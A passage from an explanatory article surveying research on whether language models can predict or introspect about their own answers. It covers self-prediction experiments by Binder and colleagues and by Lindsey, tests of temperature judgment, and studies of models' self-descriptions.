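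The agent can still exploit only the patterns that its hypotheses describe. If the other bits in the example alternated between 0 and 1, and no hypothesis described this, the agent would keep declining bets it could win. A set containing every possible world is certain to include the true one, but it gives the agent nothing to exploit. Learning is also more complicated than in the Bayesian case. If the agent simply updates every distribution in a set on what it observes, it may abandon a plan it was right to choose at the start. Kosoy and Appel had to generalise the sets to obtain an update rule that avoids this.

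### Language models that predict their own answers

A language model is a network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Once training ends, its weights are fixed, so it follows a single policy whose observations are the texts it receives. One can test whether it forecasts that policy by asking how it would answer a question, then asking the question itself and comparing the two answers.

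Errors in such tests are not evidence of a diagonal limit. A model could be made a contrarian by asking it to name its next word and then write a different one, but in the experiments below the model does not see its forecast when it produces the answer. If the model always chooses the most probable word, a correct forecast exists, and an outside program can find it by running the network on the question. The model's own forecast can be wrong for the same reasons as any other forecaster's, such as poor training or too little computation.

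In an early experiment, Binder and colleagues (2024, *Looking Inward*) fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions. They trained a second model to predict the first model's answers. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model predicted them. The researchers took this as evidence that the first model had privileged access to facts about itself.

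*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out another possible explanation. Differences between two models trained on different data may make one better at predicting itself than the other, even if neither can introspect. Including closely similar models in the comparison can test this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that researchers who made this argument found that models predict similar models better, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explains.

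Lindsey concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each can use the concepts it has learned. He does not think these experiments show that a model observes its own processing. Better self-prediction is enough for forecasting, where only the correctness of the prediction matters.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, using a setting called temperature that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judges which it was. Other models and a fresh run of the first model judge from the same instructions and sentence. If the original run does no better than they do, it could have judged just from how odd the sentence is. The paper concludes that models can seem to report their own temperature without outperforming these other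 judges.

Some tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) limit how much work a model can do before it answers. One task asks it to predict the first, second or third word of its normal answer to a question, without reasoning step by step. The third word normally depends on the two before it, so the model must anticipate those words without writing them down. If it could write out its answer first, it would only have to count to the third word. In another task, the model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts the probabilities it would give to two actions after a long chain of reasoning. A model could fail this task because the reasoning takes more computation than the forecast, much as a program limited to 1,000 steps may fail to forecast one that takes more steps.

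*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether models' descriptions of themselves predict how they behave across different situations. One control uses other models' behaviour as the forecast, to measure how much can be predicted without access to the model in question. In another, the questions are about a generic subject instead of the model. The paper finds that the self-descriptions are largely generic and that more capable models show no clear improvement. This is compatible with the result of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted their answers to individual questions after training for that task. A model may learn to predict its answer to a given question and still describe its general behaviour no better than it would describe any other model's.
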